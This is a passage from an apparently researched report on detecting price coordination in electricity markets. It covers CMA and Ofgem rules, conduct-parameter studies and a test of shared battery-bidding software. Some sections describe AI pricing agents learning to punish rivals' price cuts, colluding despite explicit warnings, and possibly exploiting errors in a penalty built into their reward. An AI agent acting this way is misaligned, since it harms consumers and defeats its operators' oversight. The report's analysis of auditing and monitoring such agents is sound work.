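By contrast, the main British ban on collusion, in Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, covers agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement, but the firms must still have knowingly cooperated. Chapter II covers a single firm's abuse of a dominant position, including unfair prices, but the authority must first prove dominance.

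In March 2026 the CMA, Britain's competition authority, set out how it applies this law to AI. Two of its four scenarios are fairly clear. Businesses break the law if they agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 case. Rivals can also break it without talking to each other, by passing confidential information through a shared pricing tool. A business that wasn't told where the tool's recommendations come from may still be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect them to draw on a rival's confidential information.

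The other two scenarios are harder. In one, programs react predictably to each other's prices, and the CMA says the ban applies only if this amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. In the other, advanced AI systems learn to coordinate although nobody intended it. The CMA says this is possible but doesn't say it would be illegal. The Q-learning programs that punished price cuts exchanged nothing except prices, so a firm using them would be hard to prosecute on this basis. The CMA could open a market investigation instead.

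If one of those programs controlled a plant behind a bottleneck, Ofgem could act against the plant's owner just as it acted against EP SHB. But the licence conditions apply only in particular situations in one market, and most places where learning agents might coordinate have no comparable rule.

### Who answers for the software

Under the constraint rule, the company that holds the generation licence is responsible even if someone else sets its bids. Ofgem states this in a guidance footnote about outside parties, but the same reasoning covers an autobidder. The company is liable even if it didn't know what the software had learned, because the breach doesn't depend on knowledge.

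A learned strategy may still make compliance harder to show. Ofgem expects generators to document how they set prices, justify their assumptions and correct their bids promptly if profits are unexpectedly high. Even an owner that can't explain its autobidder's prices could meet some of these demands by recording the bids, calculating the plant's costs separately and checking the profit every week.

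The software's supplier, by contrast, has no generation licence to breach, even if its product sets the bids of many plants. Competition law can still apply to it. The CMA warns that suppliers of pricing services may be liable if they base advice to rivals on each one's confidential information or help them exchange it. A supplier that merely sells the same well-trained program to everyone doesn't clearly do either.

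A 2024 revision of REMIT, the EU's law against energy market abuse, sets duties for companies that use algorithmic trading, in which programs decide matters such as the price, quantity or timing of an order with little or no human involvement. These companies must notify their national regulator and ACER, test and monitor their systems, set trading limits and have controls to keep the programs within the law. Regulators can also ask them to describe their strategies.

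Great Britain kept its own version of REMIT when it left the EU, so the EU's 2024 duties don't apply there automatically. The British version bans market manipulation, such as false signals about supply, even when a program places the orders. The EU duties make it easier to find out who runs an algorithm and how, but neither law makes a high price illegal merely because programs learned to charge it.

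### Fines, leniency and audits for AI agents

A fine can influence the company that owns an agent, but the agent may learn nothing from it. EP SHB's payment was due in January 2024, more than four years, or about 75,000 half-hourly periods, after the expensive bids began. An agent that learns from each period's profit could not connect the payment to those bids, so its owner would have to build the rule into its training, for example by deducting any estimated excess from its reward. The agent might then learn to exploit mistakes in the estimate.

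Leniency has a similar problem. Authorities offer lighter treatment to the first cartel member that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. If the agents coordinated by themselves, their owners may have nothing to confess. The CMA has extended leniency to businesses that exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels, including algorithmic ones, but both measures work best when somebody knows about the coordination.

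A company that tests its own agent might find it punishing rivals' price cuts. If that finding only exposes the company to a fine, the company has a reason not to test. Ofgem already counts prompt self-reporting in a company's favour. Regulators could offer similar protection to a company that reports such a finding and replaces the agent.

For audits, the CMA suggests that businesses test how a language-model agent responds to different wording and include explicit instructions against collusion. Fish and colleagues' experiments support the first suggestion, because changing a few sentences in the prompt changed prices considerably. The second takes little effort but may not be enough, since the warning to sellers under pressure from their chief executive failed.

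The economist Joseph Harrington went further in 2018 and proposed making some pricing algorithms illegal in themselves. Investigators would read the code, or feed the program market data and observe the prices it sets. Reading the code would reveal little about a language model, but feeding it market data resembles the forced price cuts that Tran and Yu used. A court could test the program's responses without having to find an agreement, but the law would have to define which responses to a rival are forbidden, since matching a competitor's price cut is often just competition.

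### When the benefit has no price

An excessive-benefit rule is already hard to apply to batteries, because their costs depend on future prices and they make money by buying low and selling high. In Regen's *ESN Transmission Constraint Licence Condition call for input response*, a group representing British storage companies asked Ofgem to explain what counts as an excessive benefit for a battery.

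The rule could work for AI agents without money if they trade a countable resource. Suppose an agent normally gives up 10 hours of computing time today in return for 11 tomorrow. Then another agent has a deadline and nowhere else to get the 10 hours, and the first agent demands 30 in return. The extra 19 hours may be an excessive benefit, or the first agent may have urgent work of its own.

Unlike Ofgem, the system's operator can investigate this by rerunning the day with the same work for the first agent but another source of computing time for the second. If the first agent still demands 30 hours, its own work probably explains the demand. If it asks for only 11, it was exploiting the second agent's dependence. The operator could then apply the 11-hour terms, much as American grid operators replace an excessive offer with a reference level.

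This comparison doesn't require a price because it measures an agent's gain against what the same agent would have gained without the bottleneck. It becomes much weaker when agents exchange favours, information or influence. An operator might find that an agent shares its results only when others depend on it, but couldn't say how much the agent had gained or whether the gain was "significantly greater" than normal. The operator also couldn't set a penalty the way Ofgem did for EP SHB, starting from £19.43 million of harm.

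The rerun can also miss coordination. If all the agents have learned to demand 30 hours whether or not anyone depends on them, the first agent will still demand 30 hours with the bottleneck removed, and it will pass. The operator would need other evidence that 11 hours was the competitive rate.

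## Telling coordinated bidding from each firm acting alone

Ofgem could penalise EP SHB without asking whether the company had coordinated with anyone. Market designers do need to ask, because the remedies differ. Puller explains that if each firm raises prices by itself, bringing in more competitors or making the large firms sell more power in advance helps. Holding auctions less often or publishing less about what rivals are doing may help more if the firms coordinate.

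High margins can come from coordinated bidding or from each firm acting alone. Economists therefore estimate how high prices would be if each firm considered only its own profit, and compare that estimate with actual prices.

### Three simulated prices for California

Puller's simulation covers the five companies that bought most of California's gas plants. He assumed that everyone else, including importers and the owners of nuclear and hydroelectric plants, sold power at cost, and he estimated how much more they would supply when the price rose. Subtracting their supply from total demand gave the residual demand for the five firms together. He studied only 5 to 6 p.m. each day. Plants had plenty of time to reach full output by then, so one with spare capacity was unlikely to still be warming up.

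He then calculated three prices for each day. The competitive price is what buyers would pay if all five firms sold at cost, and the joint-monopoly price is what a single owner of all their plants would charge. The Cournot price lies between these two and results when each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, taking the others' output as given. To find it, the computer adjusts one firm's output at a time until no firm can earn more by changing its own.

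From 1998 to 2000, the actual price averaged $16.22 per MWh above the competitive price and $52.03 below the joint-monopoly price. It was $3.28 above the Cournot price, a difference that could be due to chance. The firms seemed to be using little more than their individual market power. That explanation fits June to August 2000 less well. The actual price then averaged $43 above the Cournot price, though it was still far below the joint-monopoly price.

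### Putting a number on conduct

If two firms collude while three others compete fully, the price might be about the same as if all five acted alone. Puller therefore also estimated how each firm behaved.

Suppose a firm sells 2,000 MWh, and each extra megawatt-hour it offers lowers the price by 1 cent. If it sells one more, it earns the price minus the cost of producing that megawatt-hour, but it loses 1 cent on each of the 2,000, or $20. If it cares only about its own profit, it stops adding output when the price is $20 above that cost. If five such firms maximise their joint profit, each also counts the $20 that each of the other four would lose, so they stop when the price is $100 above cost. A firm that ignores its effect on the price keeps adding output until the price equals its cost of producing one more megawatt-hour.

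One formula covers all three cases:

price − marginal cost = θ × the firm's output × fall in price per extra megawatt-hour

The conduct parameter, θ, is 0 under perfect competition, 1 when each firm acts alone and 5 when five equal firms act as a monopoly. Puller added a term for firms running at full capacity, which can have high margins without withholding output.

| Period | Average margin per MWh | Elasticity of residual demand | Conduct (θ) |
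|---|---|---|---|
| July 1998 to mid-April 1999 | $10.88 | 2.38 | 0.97 |
| Mid-April 1999 to November 2000 | $26.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| June to November 2000 only | $74.05 | 0.69 | 1.54 |

The elasticity is the percentage by which residual demand falls when the price rises by 1%. Margins more than doubled from the first period to the second, but conduct stayed the same. Buyers had fewer alternatives to the large firms, so these firms earned higher margins by acting in their own interest just as they had before.

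In the second half of 2000, conduct became somewhat less competitive. The figures for AES, Duke and Reliant stayed close to 1, but Southern's was 1.46 and Dynegy's was 2.39. Dynegy's figure is probably too high, because Puller's data covered only about 68% of its capacity, and understating a firm's output makes a given margin look more collusive than it is.

Forward contracts cause the opposite error. If the firm in the example had sold half of its 2,000 MWh in advance, a 1-cent fall in price would cost it only $10, so a margin of $20 would mean a θ of 2 instead of 1. Puller had no data on contracts and thinks his estimates for 2000 are probably too low. He can't rule out some tacit collusion by Southern and Dynegy, and he warns against using the method to decide whether firms broke competition law.

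Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia (2007), in *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, simulated the electricity markets of California, New England and PJM in the summer of 1999. Prices in New England and PJM looked far more competitive than the Cournot model predicted until the model included sellers' commitments to supply retail customers at fixed prices. With those commitments included, the model's prices were similar to actual prices in all three markets. A monitor without contract data could therefore mistake firms that use all their market power for competitive ones, or a cartel for firms acting alone.

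Estimates of conduct also depend on estimates of residual demand. Orea and Steinbuks (2012), in *Estimating Market Power in Homogenous Product Markets Using a Composed Error Model*, let conduct in California vary between firms and over time, and again found it closer to Cournot than to collusion. Estimated conduct rose above the Cournot level in late 2000 when they used elasticities based on Puller's work, but not when they used ones based on Power Exchange bids.

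### The case for coordination in 2000

Ilias and Reynolds argue that the five firms did coordinate in 2000, but only when demand was moderate. They sorted the hours of that summer into ten equal groups by demand. Rearranging Puller's formula, they calculated each firm's conduct in each hour as the margin (as a share of the price) times the elasticity, divided by the firm's share of the five firms' output. A value of 2.5 means that the five firms behave as if there were only two. Conduct averaged 0.83 in the lowest-demand group, 2.96 in the sixth group and 0.73 in the highest.

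Their explanation resembles the three-firm example, where A can raise the price alone when demand is 850 MW but needs help at 750 MW. Coordination is most profitable at intermediate demand, because a firm doesn't need partners when demand is very high, and other suppliers can replace whatever the five firms hold back when it is very low. The profitable capacity that the firms left unused followed the same pattern, rising from 270 MW in the lowest group to about 1,000 MW in the sixth and falling to about 300 MW in the highest.

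Ilias and Reynolds say this agrees with Puller's result, because demand is usually near its daily peak between 5 and 6 p.m. This only partly reconciles the two studies, since demand at 5 p.m. on a mild October day may still be moderate compared with demand over the whole summer.

The calculation is also sensitive to cost errors in some of the hours where it indicates coordination. In the fourth group, conduct averaged 2.90 and the elasticity averaged 4.0. For a firm with a fifth of the output, an error in its estimated cost equal to 5% of the price would change the conduct estimate by 0.05 × 4.0 ÷ 0.2, or 1.0. In the highest-demand group, where the elasticity averaged 0.2, the same error would change the estimate by only 0.05.

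To be cautious, the two economists generally chose the higher of the available cost estimates, which makes conduct look more competitive. But they also set conduct to zero whenever the margin was negative, so errors that lowered conduct couldn't fully offset errors that raised it. In the lowest-demand group, the average margin was minus 42%, yet average conduct was 0.83, close to what they would expect from firms using their market power without coordinating. The pattern across the ten groups is suggestive, but not strong evidence that the firms coordinated.

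### Estimating conduct without cost data

All these economists could calculate costs from engineering data. In most industries, researchers have to infer costs and conduct together from the way prices respond to changes in demand. The economist Kenneth Corts showed in 1999 that these estimates can be badly wrong if firms collude, because they are based on how margins change with demand, which may reveal little about how high the margins are. For example, a cartel may have to lower its price when demand is strong, because that is when its members would profit most from cheating, and researchers could mistake the lower price for competition.

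Kim and Knittel (2004), in *Biases in Static Oligopoly Models?*, used California data to measure the error in estimating firms' conduct without knowing their costs. On their scale, 0 is perfect competition, 1 is joint monopoly and 0.2 is five equal firms acting alone. With known costs, conduct was between 0.070 and 0.073 across three assumed shapes for residual demand. When they estimated conduct as if they didn't know the costs, the same three shapes gave 0.063, 0.162 and 0.226.

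One of these estimates is nearly right and another is three times too high, but a monitor without cost data couldn't tell which was which. The method also misjudged changes over time. It showed a significant rise in market power in 2000, although the known costs indicate that conduct barely changed. It placed the most market power at weekends instead of on weekday afternoons, and it implied that more expensive emissions permits made power cheaper to produce.

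Some uncertainty remains even when the costs are known. Kim and Knittel's figure for weekday afternoons was 0.092, or 0.46 on Puller's scale, less than half of his 0.97. Part of the difference may be because they used a single cost for the whole system, while Puller used each firm's own.

### Could a firm have earned more by itself?

Another approach is to rerun an auction with one firm's offers changed and its rivals' offers left alone. If the firm could have made more money by selling more, it wasn't playing its best response, and it may have been holding back for the benefit of a group.

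Sweeting (2004), in *Market Power in the England and Wales Wholesale Electricity Market 1995-2000*, used this test to investigate a rise in margins that occurred as the two largest generators, National Power and PowerGen, lost market share. Between January 1995 and September 2000, their combined share of the market's capacity fell from almost 65% to less than 30%. Margins should have fallen too, but the average margin rose from 4% of the price in 1995–96 to 33% in 1998–99.

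Sweeting wrote a program that imitated how the operator chose plants and set prices. For each Wednesday, he tried 15 changes to each generator's price bids, from halving them to doubling them, and found the most profitable. He also had to allow for contracts, which public evidence suggested covered as much as 90% of the two firms' output. He cautiously assumed 70%.

| Assumption | 1995 and most of 1996 | 1997 to 2000 |
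|---|---|---|
| No contracts | Both firms could gain by producing less | Both firms mostly close to their best response |
| Contracts for 70% of output | PowerGen mostly close to its best response, National Power somewhat further away | Both firms could gain by producing more |

The generators' bids in the late 1990s look like ordinary profit-seeking if the analysis ignores their contracts, but including the contracts shows that they were giving up profit. Until 2000, each generator could typically have gained by running the equivalent of two to four more large coal units. From April to September 1997, better bids would have earned National Power about £258,000 more a day and added about £15,000 in start-up costs.

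Sweeting then tested changes to both firms' bids together. Their combined output was never significantly below the level that would have maximised their joint profit, so tacit collusion remains a possible explanation. But high prices today may also persuade buyers to accept higher prices in next year's contracts. Each generator could have withheld output for that reason without coordinating with the other, and a test based on one day's profit can't detect that motive.

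### When firms miss profits through lack of skill

Researchers rarely see the contracts on which this test depends. Wolak had them for one Australian generator and found, according to Sweeting, that its bids were close to the most profitable ones. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) infers each Texas firm's contracted quantity from its offers. A firm prefers a higher price when it produces more than it has contracted to deliver and a lower price when it produces less, so it should offer above its cost in the first case and below its cost in the second. The contracted quantity should therefore be where the firm's offers cross its costs.

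This shortcut could hide collusion. A firm that also wanted to raise its partners' profits would ask for more than its cost even when its sales equaled its contracts. The economists would then underestimate its contracts, and its high offers would look more like ordinary self-interest.

Hortaçsu and Puller studied auctions held from September 2001 to January 2003 in a market that corrects last-minute imbalances between electricity supply and demand. For each auction, they calculated which offers would have earned a firm the most, given its rivals' actual offers. Firms with a lot at stake made offers fairly close to these. Many smaller firms asked for prices that rose so steeply with quantity that they sold little power, even when selling more would have been profitable.

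These small firms would look to a monitor as if they were withholding power. But in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, an earlier version of the research, Hortacsu and Puller found that collusion, transmission limits and the cost of adjusting plants couldn't explain the steep offers. Traders said small firms bid this way because a skilled trading desk is expensive and they have little to gain from one. The small firms' performance improved by about 10% a year. Their poor bidding wasted more resources than the large firms' use of market power did.

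Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, also found that Texas firms differed greatly in how they departed from equilibrium bidding, and that these departures raised production costs. Even firms that learn may take years. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) cite research by Doraszelski and co-authors on a newly deregulated British electricity market, where equilibrium theory could explain the bids only after three to four years.

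Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for National Power and PowerGen, which had large sums at stake every day. That explanation is harder to judge in Alberta, where David Brown and Andrew Eckert tested firms' bids from a period when some large sellers seemed to be marking their offers so that rivals could recognise them. In a review, Brown and colleagues report that firms could have raised their expected profits by unilaterally changing their bids. This fits coordination, but they caution that missed profits can have other explanations, and Brown and Eckert had described problems with the method in 2021.

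### Looking for price wars

Collusion may also leave a pattern over time. In a theory by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, cartel members can't observe each other's output. When the price drops, they don't know whether somebody cheated or demand was weak, so they all compete hard for a while before returning to the high price.

Natalia Fabra and Juan Toro looked for this pattern in Spain's daily electricity prices from 1998. Brown and colleagues report that Fabra and Toro found two pricing regimes, and that the chance of a price war depended on the two main firms' market shares, revenues and contracts. The contracts came from a scheme that eased Spain's move to competition. Bushnell and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the contracts provided a foundation for tacit collusion.

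The dependence on market shares is better evidence than the price swings alone, although it too can arise without coordination. A wet week lowers the price of power and gives the firm with more hydroelectric plants a bigger share of the market.

Price wars are an unreliable sign of collusion, because a cartel that never breaks down won't have any and because theories of collusion differ on when prices should fall. Green and Porter predict a price war after demand unexpectedly drops. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner predict lower margins when demand is high, for the same reason as in Corts's criticism. If low prices can be a sign of a cartel both when demand is high and when it is low, a monitor has to decide which theory it is testing before it looks at the data.

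### When no firm can do better alone

Firms can coordinate and still pass the best-response test if none of them has a reason to cheat. The three-firm example shows how. Demand is 750 MW, and the firms offer each megawatt of capacity either at $30 or above $60.

| Offered at $30 by A, B and C | Price | A's hourly profit | Most that A could gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 and 400 MW | $30 | $0 | $0 |
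| 250, 250 and 249 MW | $60 | $7,500 | About $27 |
| 200, 200 and 200 MW | $60 | $6,000 | About $4,500 |

When each firm offers 200 MW, firm A could sell another 149 MW without lowering the price, so the test detects that it is holding back. When the offers are 250, 250 and 249 MW, the price returns to $30 if any firm offers one more megawatt at $30. A firm could still gain $27, but no real study could detect that.

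All three firms therefore pass, just as they would if everyone offered 400 MW and the price were $30. The test catches only firms that hold back more than is needed to reach a price of $60.

The $30 and $60 prices are both stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, and an auction can have several. Brown and colleagues warn that a best-response test can't detect firms that coordinate on a more profitable equilibrium instead of a less profitable one. Sweeting tested the British generators' bids directly because he knew margins might have risen through a switch between equilibria. The bids failed the test, which counts against that explanation if his assumptions about contracts are right. If the bids had passed, he still couldn't have ruled out coordination.

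This also limits what Puller's result can prove. California's firms submitted whole schedules of offers, and in theory such an auction can have many equilibria, with prices up to the Cournot level. A conduct parameter of 1 is strong evidence against joint monopoly, but we can't tell from it whether the firms had coordinated on the equilibrium with the highest price.

A monitor could calculate the cheapest equilibrium and compare it with what happened. In the example, this would show that buyers overpaid by $22,500 an hour. It wouldn't show how the firms reached $60, and they may have done so by accident. Suppose all three start by offering 400 MW at $30. Nobody is making a profit, so A and B lose nothing if they each cut the amount they offer at $30 to 250 MW. C can then raise the price to $60 by itself. After that, a firm that offers more loses about $7,500 an hour.

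### Applying these tests to learning agents

Programs that learn by trial and error have such accidents all the time, because they experiment at random. A group of them could drift from $30 to $60 without any learning to punish a rival, and stay there because every small increase in cheap supply is so costly. The market that researchers use to test pricing agents, where products cost $1 to make, wouldn't reveal this tendency because it has only one Nash price, $1.47.

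Forcing a firm to compete harder, as Tran and Yu did, wouldn't expose the problem either. If a monitor makes A offer one more megawatt at $30, the price collapses and A loses money, but B and C don't retaliate. An operator that can copy the agents would do better to restart them many times from different offers. If they reach $60 from almost any starting point, the auction's rules probably favour the expensive outcome, and changing the rules may work better than replacing the agents.

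In other ways, AI agents are easier to test than power companies. Sweeting had to imitate the operator's software, whereas the operator of a trading platform can rerun its own software with every offer on record. It may also know each agent's objective. If an agent's reward includes a rival's profit, nobody needs to estimate a conduct parameter. But a reward based only on the agent's own profit doesn't rule out coordination, since the Q-learning programs that learned to punish price cuts had rewards of that kind.

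The operator still needs to know about commitments outside its platform. An agent that has promised to deliver goods elsewhere at a fixed price has the same mixed incentives as a generator with contracts. In Britain, the assumption about contracts reversed the result. The operator also needs to know the agents' costs, and Kim and Knittel's results are a good reason not to infer them from prices.

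Imperfect learning is likely to cause many false alarms. In Texas, a firm's size gave some indication of its skill, but size may be a weaker guide for AI agents because a small business can rent the same model as a large one. To check whether an agent that offers too little has failed to learn, an operator could place a copy of it among simulated rivals that never change their offers. Holding back can't lead these rivals to cooperate, so an agent that still passes up easy profit is probably unskilled or following a habit it learned elsewhere. Tran and Yu's agents that charged $2 and never punished anyone would fail this check, and their owner might solve the problem by retraining them to notice the missed profit.

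All of these tests require a number for how well an agent did. A language-model agent told to "be helpful to the team" has no such number, so the operator would have to choose one, such as the hours of useful work completed, and the result would depend on that choice. If the operator counts only an agent's own finished tasks, an agent that stops to help a colleague passes up a gain, just as a cartel member does.

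## Testing whether shared bidding software aligns rivals

Rival owners of Australian batteries often get their bidding software from the same supplier. Eschenbaum (2026) tested whether that software holds a battery back when selling more power would hurt the supplier's other customers. Like Sweeting's test of British generators, the method first checks whether a seller passed up profit. It then checks whether the seller's restraint helped rivals that use the same software. This study is the closest that research on a real power market has come to showing whether shared software can align competitors.

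### Bidding every five minutes

A battery makes money by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. In Australia, batteries bid in the same five-minute auctions as other generators, but a battery's owner sets ten prices for charging as well as ten for selling. Owners must give a brief reason each time they move quantities between those prices.

Suppose a battery offers 60 MW at $90 and 40 MW at $300 (all prices here are in Australian dollars). If the market clears at $100, the battery sells 60 MW and saves the rest of its energy. That may be sensible, because the price could be higher an hour later.

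Owners leave most of this work to autobidders. To build a bid, the software forecasts prices, checks how full the battery is and applies the owner's limits on wear and risk. According to Tesla's product page *Autobidder*, the company's software bids to maximise the value of storage projects. In Renew Economy's *It's been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*, the commentator Declan Kelly argues that a large battery without such software would fall behind its competitors or need a big trading team. The average large battery earned $150,000 per megawatt in 2024, or $15 million for a 100 MW battery.

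### Which software bids for which battery

The market operator doesn't record who supplies each battery's software. Eschenbaum inferred the suppliers from investor filings, product pages, owners' statements and the make of the equipment, and linked 42 of 52 batteries to 11 providers. Tesla and Fluence, which sells Mosaic, account for about two-thirds of the linked capacity.

| Region | Batteries linked | Providers | Largest provider's share of linked capacity |
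|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 11 | 5 | Fluence, 63% |
| Queensland | 10 | 4 | Tesla, 59% |
| Victoria | 12 | 5 | Tesla, 57% |
| South Australia | 9 | 7 | AGL's own software, 29% |

In Queensland and Victoria, the concentration index for batteries is more than twice as high by software provider as by owner. A test for jointly pivotal sellers would miss this concentration if it grouped batteries only by owner.

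### Why moving together proves little

On 1 July 2025, the market operator began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held, along with each battery's figures for the previous day. Eschenbaum compared the correlation between pairs of batteries' bids before and after this change. A correlation of 1 means the bids move in perfect step, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Pair of batteries | Bid levels, before | Bid levels, after | Timing of changes, before | Timing of changes, after |
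|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

After the change, batteries in the same region with the same provider adjusted their bids at the same moments much more often. The correlation between their bid levels hardly changed, while the correlations for all other pairs fell.

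Neither pattern is evidence of coordination. If one provider's forecast for 7 p.m. rises from $120 to $150, it makes sense to raise the 6 p.m. offers for all its batteries, even if the software maximizes each owner's profit separately. Another provider's batteries follow a different forecast, so their offers move less closely with those of the first group.

Shared forecasts can still cost consumers money. Suppose consumers use 100 MWh in a quiet hour at $90 per MWh and 200 MWh in a busy hour at $110 per MWh. They pay $31,000 in total. If most batteries follow one forecast, prices may track scarcity more closely and become $80 and $120. The average of the two prices is still $100, but the bill rises to $32,000. Eschenbaum proves a general version of this result in a model where every provider serves each owner separately.

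### Changing one bid and rerunning the auction

To look for coordination itself, Eschenbaum first estimated the value of each battery's stored energy. The calculation works backwards from 10 p.m., when any leftover energy earns the overnight price. At each earlier five-minute step, it compares selling, charging and waiting, using the prices that followed similar conditions in the previous 90 days. In the evening, when a battery and the rest of its region's fleet were both moderately full, a stored megawatt-hour was typically worth about $132.

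Eschenbaum then picked evening auctions in which a battery had offered some capacity just above the clearing price. The test moves 10%, 25% or 50% of that capacity down to the clearing price, leaves everyone else's bids alone and reruns the auction with an open-source copy of the operator's software. Each rerun gives a new price and new sales for every battery in the region.

Suppose the price is $100 per MWh, the owner already sells 50 MW, and its stored energy is worth $60 per MWh. Selling another 10 MW would cut the price to $98. Over an hour, the owner would make 10 × ($98 − $60) = $380 on the extra power and lose 50 × $2 = $100 on what it was already selling. It would gain $280, so an owner that cares only about its own profit should sell the extra power.

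If a rival with the same software is selling 200 MW, it loses 200 × $2 = $400. Holding back makes sense only if the software gives the rival's profit enough weight:

minimum weight = owner's gain ÷ loss to same-provider rivals

Here the minimum weight is 280 ÷ 400, or 0.70. If same-provider rivals are selling 600 MW, they lose $1,200 and the minimum falls to 0.23. The more capacity a provider serves, the less weight its software has to give each rival before it holds a battery back.

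On this scale, 0 means that only the owner's profit counts, and 1 means that a dollar for a same-provider rival counts as much as a dollar for the owner. (On Puller's scale for California, 1 meant that each firm acted alone.) Any profitable change that the owner failed to make contradicts a weight of 0. Eschenbaum squared the missed profits to give large ones the most influence, then looked for the weight between 0 and 1 that left the smallest total unexplained.

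### A weight near one

The test covered 49,481 bid changes for 12 Tesla and 7 Fluence batteries between April 2025 and February 2026. Eschenbaum sorted the results by the provider's share of near-margin capacity, the battery capacity offered close to the clearing price. The table gives the estimated weight for energy bids and the share of the total at a weight of 0 that it explains.

| Provider's near-margin share | Tesla: weight | Tesla: explained | Fluence: weight | Fluence: explained |
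|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |
| 70–80% | 0.31 | 9.2% | 0.00 | Under 0.1% |

The weight of 1 in the top row means little because it explains almost nothing. Above 70%, too few auctions had several owners using the same provider for a reliable estimate. Between 30% and 70%, the software seems to treat rival owners' batteries much like parts of one fleet. Tesla's share fell within this range in 98% of Queensland's evening auctions, and Fluence's did in 80% of Victoria's.

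Eschenbaum checked whether hindsight could explain the result, since a change may look profitable only after the price is known. If hindsight were the explanation, the signal should be strongest for bids submitted long before the auction. Instead, it was concentrated in bids changed within the last 15 minutes, when forecasts are most accurate, and disappeared for bids more than an hour old.

A lower price hurts every seller, so Eschenbaum also replaced the same-provider rivals with batteries that matched them in number and capacity but had different owners and providers. None of the 500 placebo groups explained the restraint as well as the real group. The test also correctly estimated a weight of 1 when applied to how much owners using Tesla's software valued their own other batteries.

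Bids to provide frequency services, in which a battery stands ready to steady the grid, showed no sign of alignment. This is weak evidence either way, because all the changes to those bids together would have moved the profits of rivals using the same provider by less than $5, compared with $559,000 for energy bids.

### Doubts about the size of the weight

The placebo groups support a link to the provider, but they also make the weight of 1 less impressive. In the 30–70% range, regard for same-provider rivals explains 19.6% of Tesla's total, while the average placebo group explains 13.2%. About two-thirds of the apparent effect would therefore appear even among batteries that share only size and timing. The difference is larger for Fluence, at 9.7% compared with 2.1% for the average placebo group.

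When Eschenbaum shuffled the rivals' losses among the test cases, Tesla's weight still came out at 1 in most shuffles. Almost any loss to others helps explain an owner's restraint, so the estimate tends to reach its maximum. The better evidence is that the real losses explained far more of the missed profit than the shuffled ones did, but most of it remains unexplained in every row of the table.

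Some of it may come from errors in the value of stored energy. In the worked example, if that energy were worth $71 instead of $60, the owner's gain would fall from $280 to $170 and the minimum weight would fall from 0.70 to 0.43. At $88, the gain would be zero.

For Fluence, a constant hidden cost of $8 to $28 per MWh would explain as much as regard for rivals does. Eschenbaum compares these figures with $11, the largest change in the estimated values under different calculation settings, but that reflects only numerical error. The model appears to charge about $1 per MWh for battery wear. An owner worried about the battery's warranty might put that cost $15 or $20 higher and hold back output for that reason alone.

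For Tesla, the hidden cost would have to be $16 in one of the four share bands and $59 in another. No constant cost per megawatt-hour would work in the other two, because some changes raised the owner's profit even though the battery being tested discharged no extra energy. In the worked example, the owner gains only because it sells more. The gains without extra discharge might instead come from the owner's other batteries or from small errors in the rerun, and they need a closer look before anyone relies on them.

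The test counts an owner's batteries in the region but not its other power plants or its contracts, which may also give it a reason to hold back. If the owner in the example also sold 200 MW from a gas plant, the $2 fall in price would cost it another $400, and it would hold back even if it didn't care about any rival. Eschenbaum replies that such an owner's restraint should match the placebo groups' losses just as closely as it matches the losses of same-provider rivals. This argument is reasonable but indirect. In Britain, an assumption about contracts reversed the result, and the Australian Energy Regulator now has contract data that could settle the question in this case.

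The provider map is also weak. Half of Tesla's 14 assignments are only "probable", usually inferred from the battery's Tesla hardware, which normally comes with Tesla's software. The map can't show when an owner switched providers. It also lists only two Fluence batteries in Queensland, both under the company Akaysha, but the test includes Fluence batteries there even though it is supposed to require two different owners.

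Random mistakes in the map would probably hide a provider effect more often than create one. Other researchers can check most of the analysis, since the bids, the map and the auction software are public. For now the finding comes from one author and one market.

### How software could come to protect rivals

Nobody has shown that either company designed its software to protect other customers' profits, and the test can't reveal what the code does. Tesla may have a financial motive for such a design. According to Eschenbaum, its standard arrangement includes a share of the revenue, so the company has an interest in what all its customers earn.

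The software could also lead batteries to withhold power together by mistake. Suppose five batteries with the same provider usually release 10 MW each at the same time, and the price drops from $100 to $90. A program that attributes the whole drop to its own battery would calculate a gain of 10 × ($90 − $60) = $300 on the extra power and a loss of 50 × $10 = $500 on its existing sales. It would withhold the extra 10 MW, although releasing it alone would have raised its owner's profit by $280. The five batteries would then be coordinating, but this would not be tacit collusion, because none of the programs accounts for retaliation by rivals.

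A shared mistake of this kind might also pass the placebo check. Batteries with the same software tend to sell at the same moments, so their losses from a price cut are largest when the software is holding capacity back. The placebo groups match the real ones in capacity but not in how much they are selling at that moment.

### What the restraint cost

Eschenbaum estimates that the restraint cost consumers $5.5 million a year, of which $3.1 million came from Tesla's batteries and $2.4 million from Fluence's. In the auctions behind this estimate, one owner's most profitable change would have lowered the price by a median of $1.28 per MWh and an average of $2.70.

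Eschenbaum considers the total conservative because it is calculated by changing one owner's bid at a time, and full coordination could move much more capacity. But the total could also be too high. A battery that sells more at 6 p.m. has less to sell at 7 p.m., which may raise the 7 p.m. price, and the estimate doesn't subtract that increase. It also includes every profitable change in the affected range, even though regard for rivals explains only part of the missed profit.

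Owners gave up very little profit. In the clearest cases, where a change was profitable for the owner but unprofitable once same-provider rivals' profits were taken into account, owners gave up about $28,600 over ten months and those rivals kept $54,200. A single 100 MW battery earns hundreds of times what the owners gave up in a year, so an owner checking its accounts probably wouldn't notice the loss.

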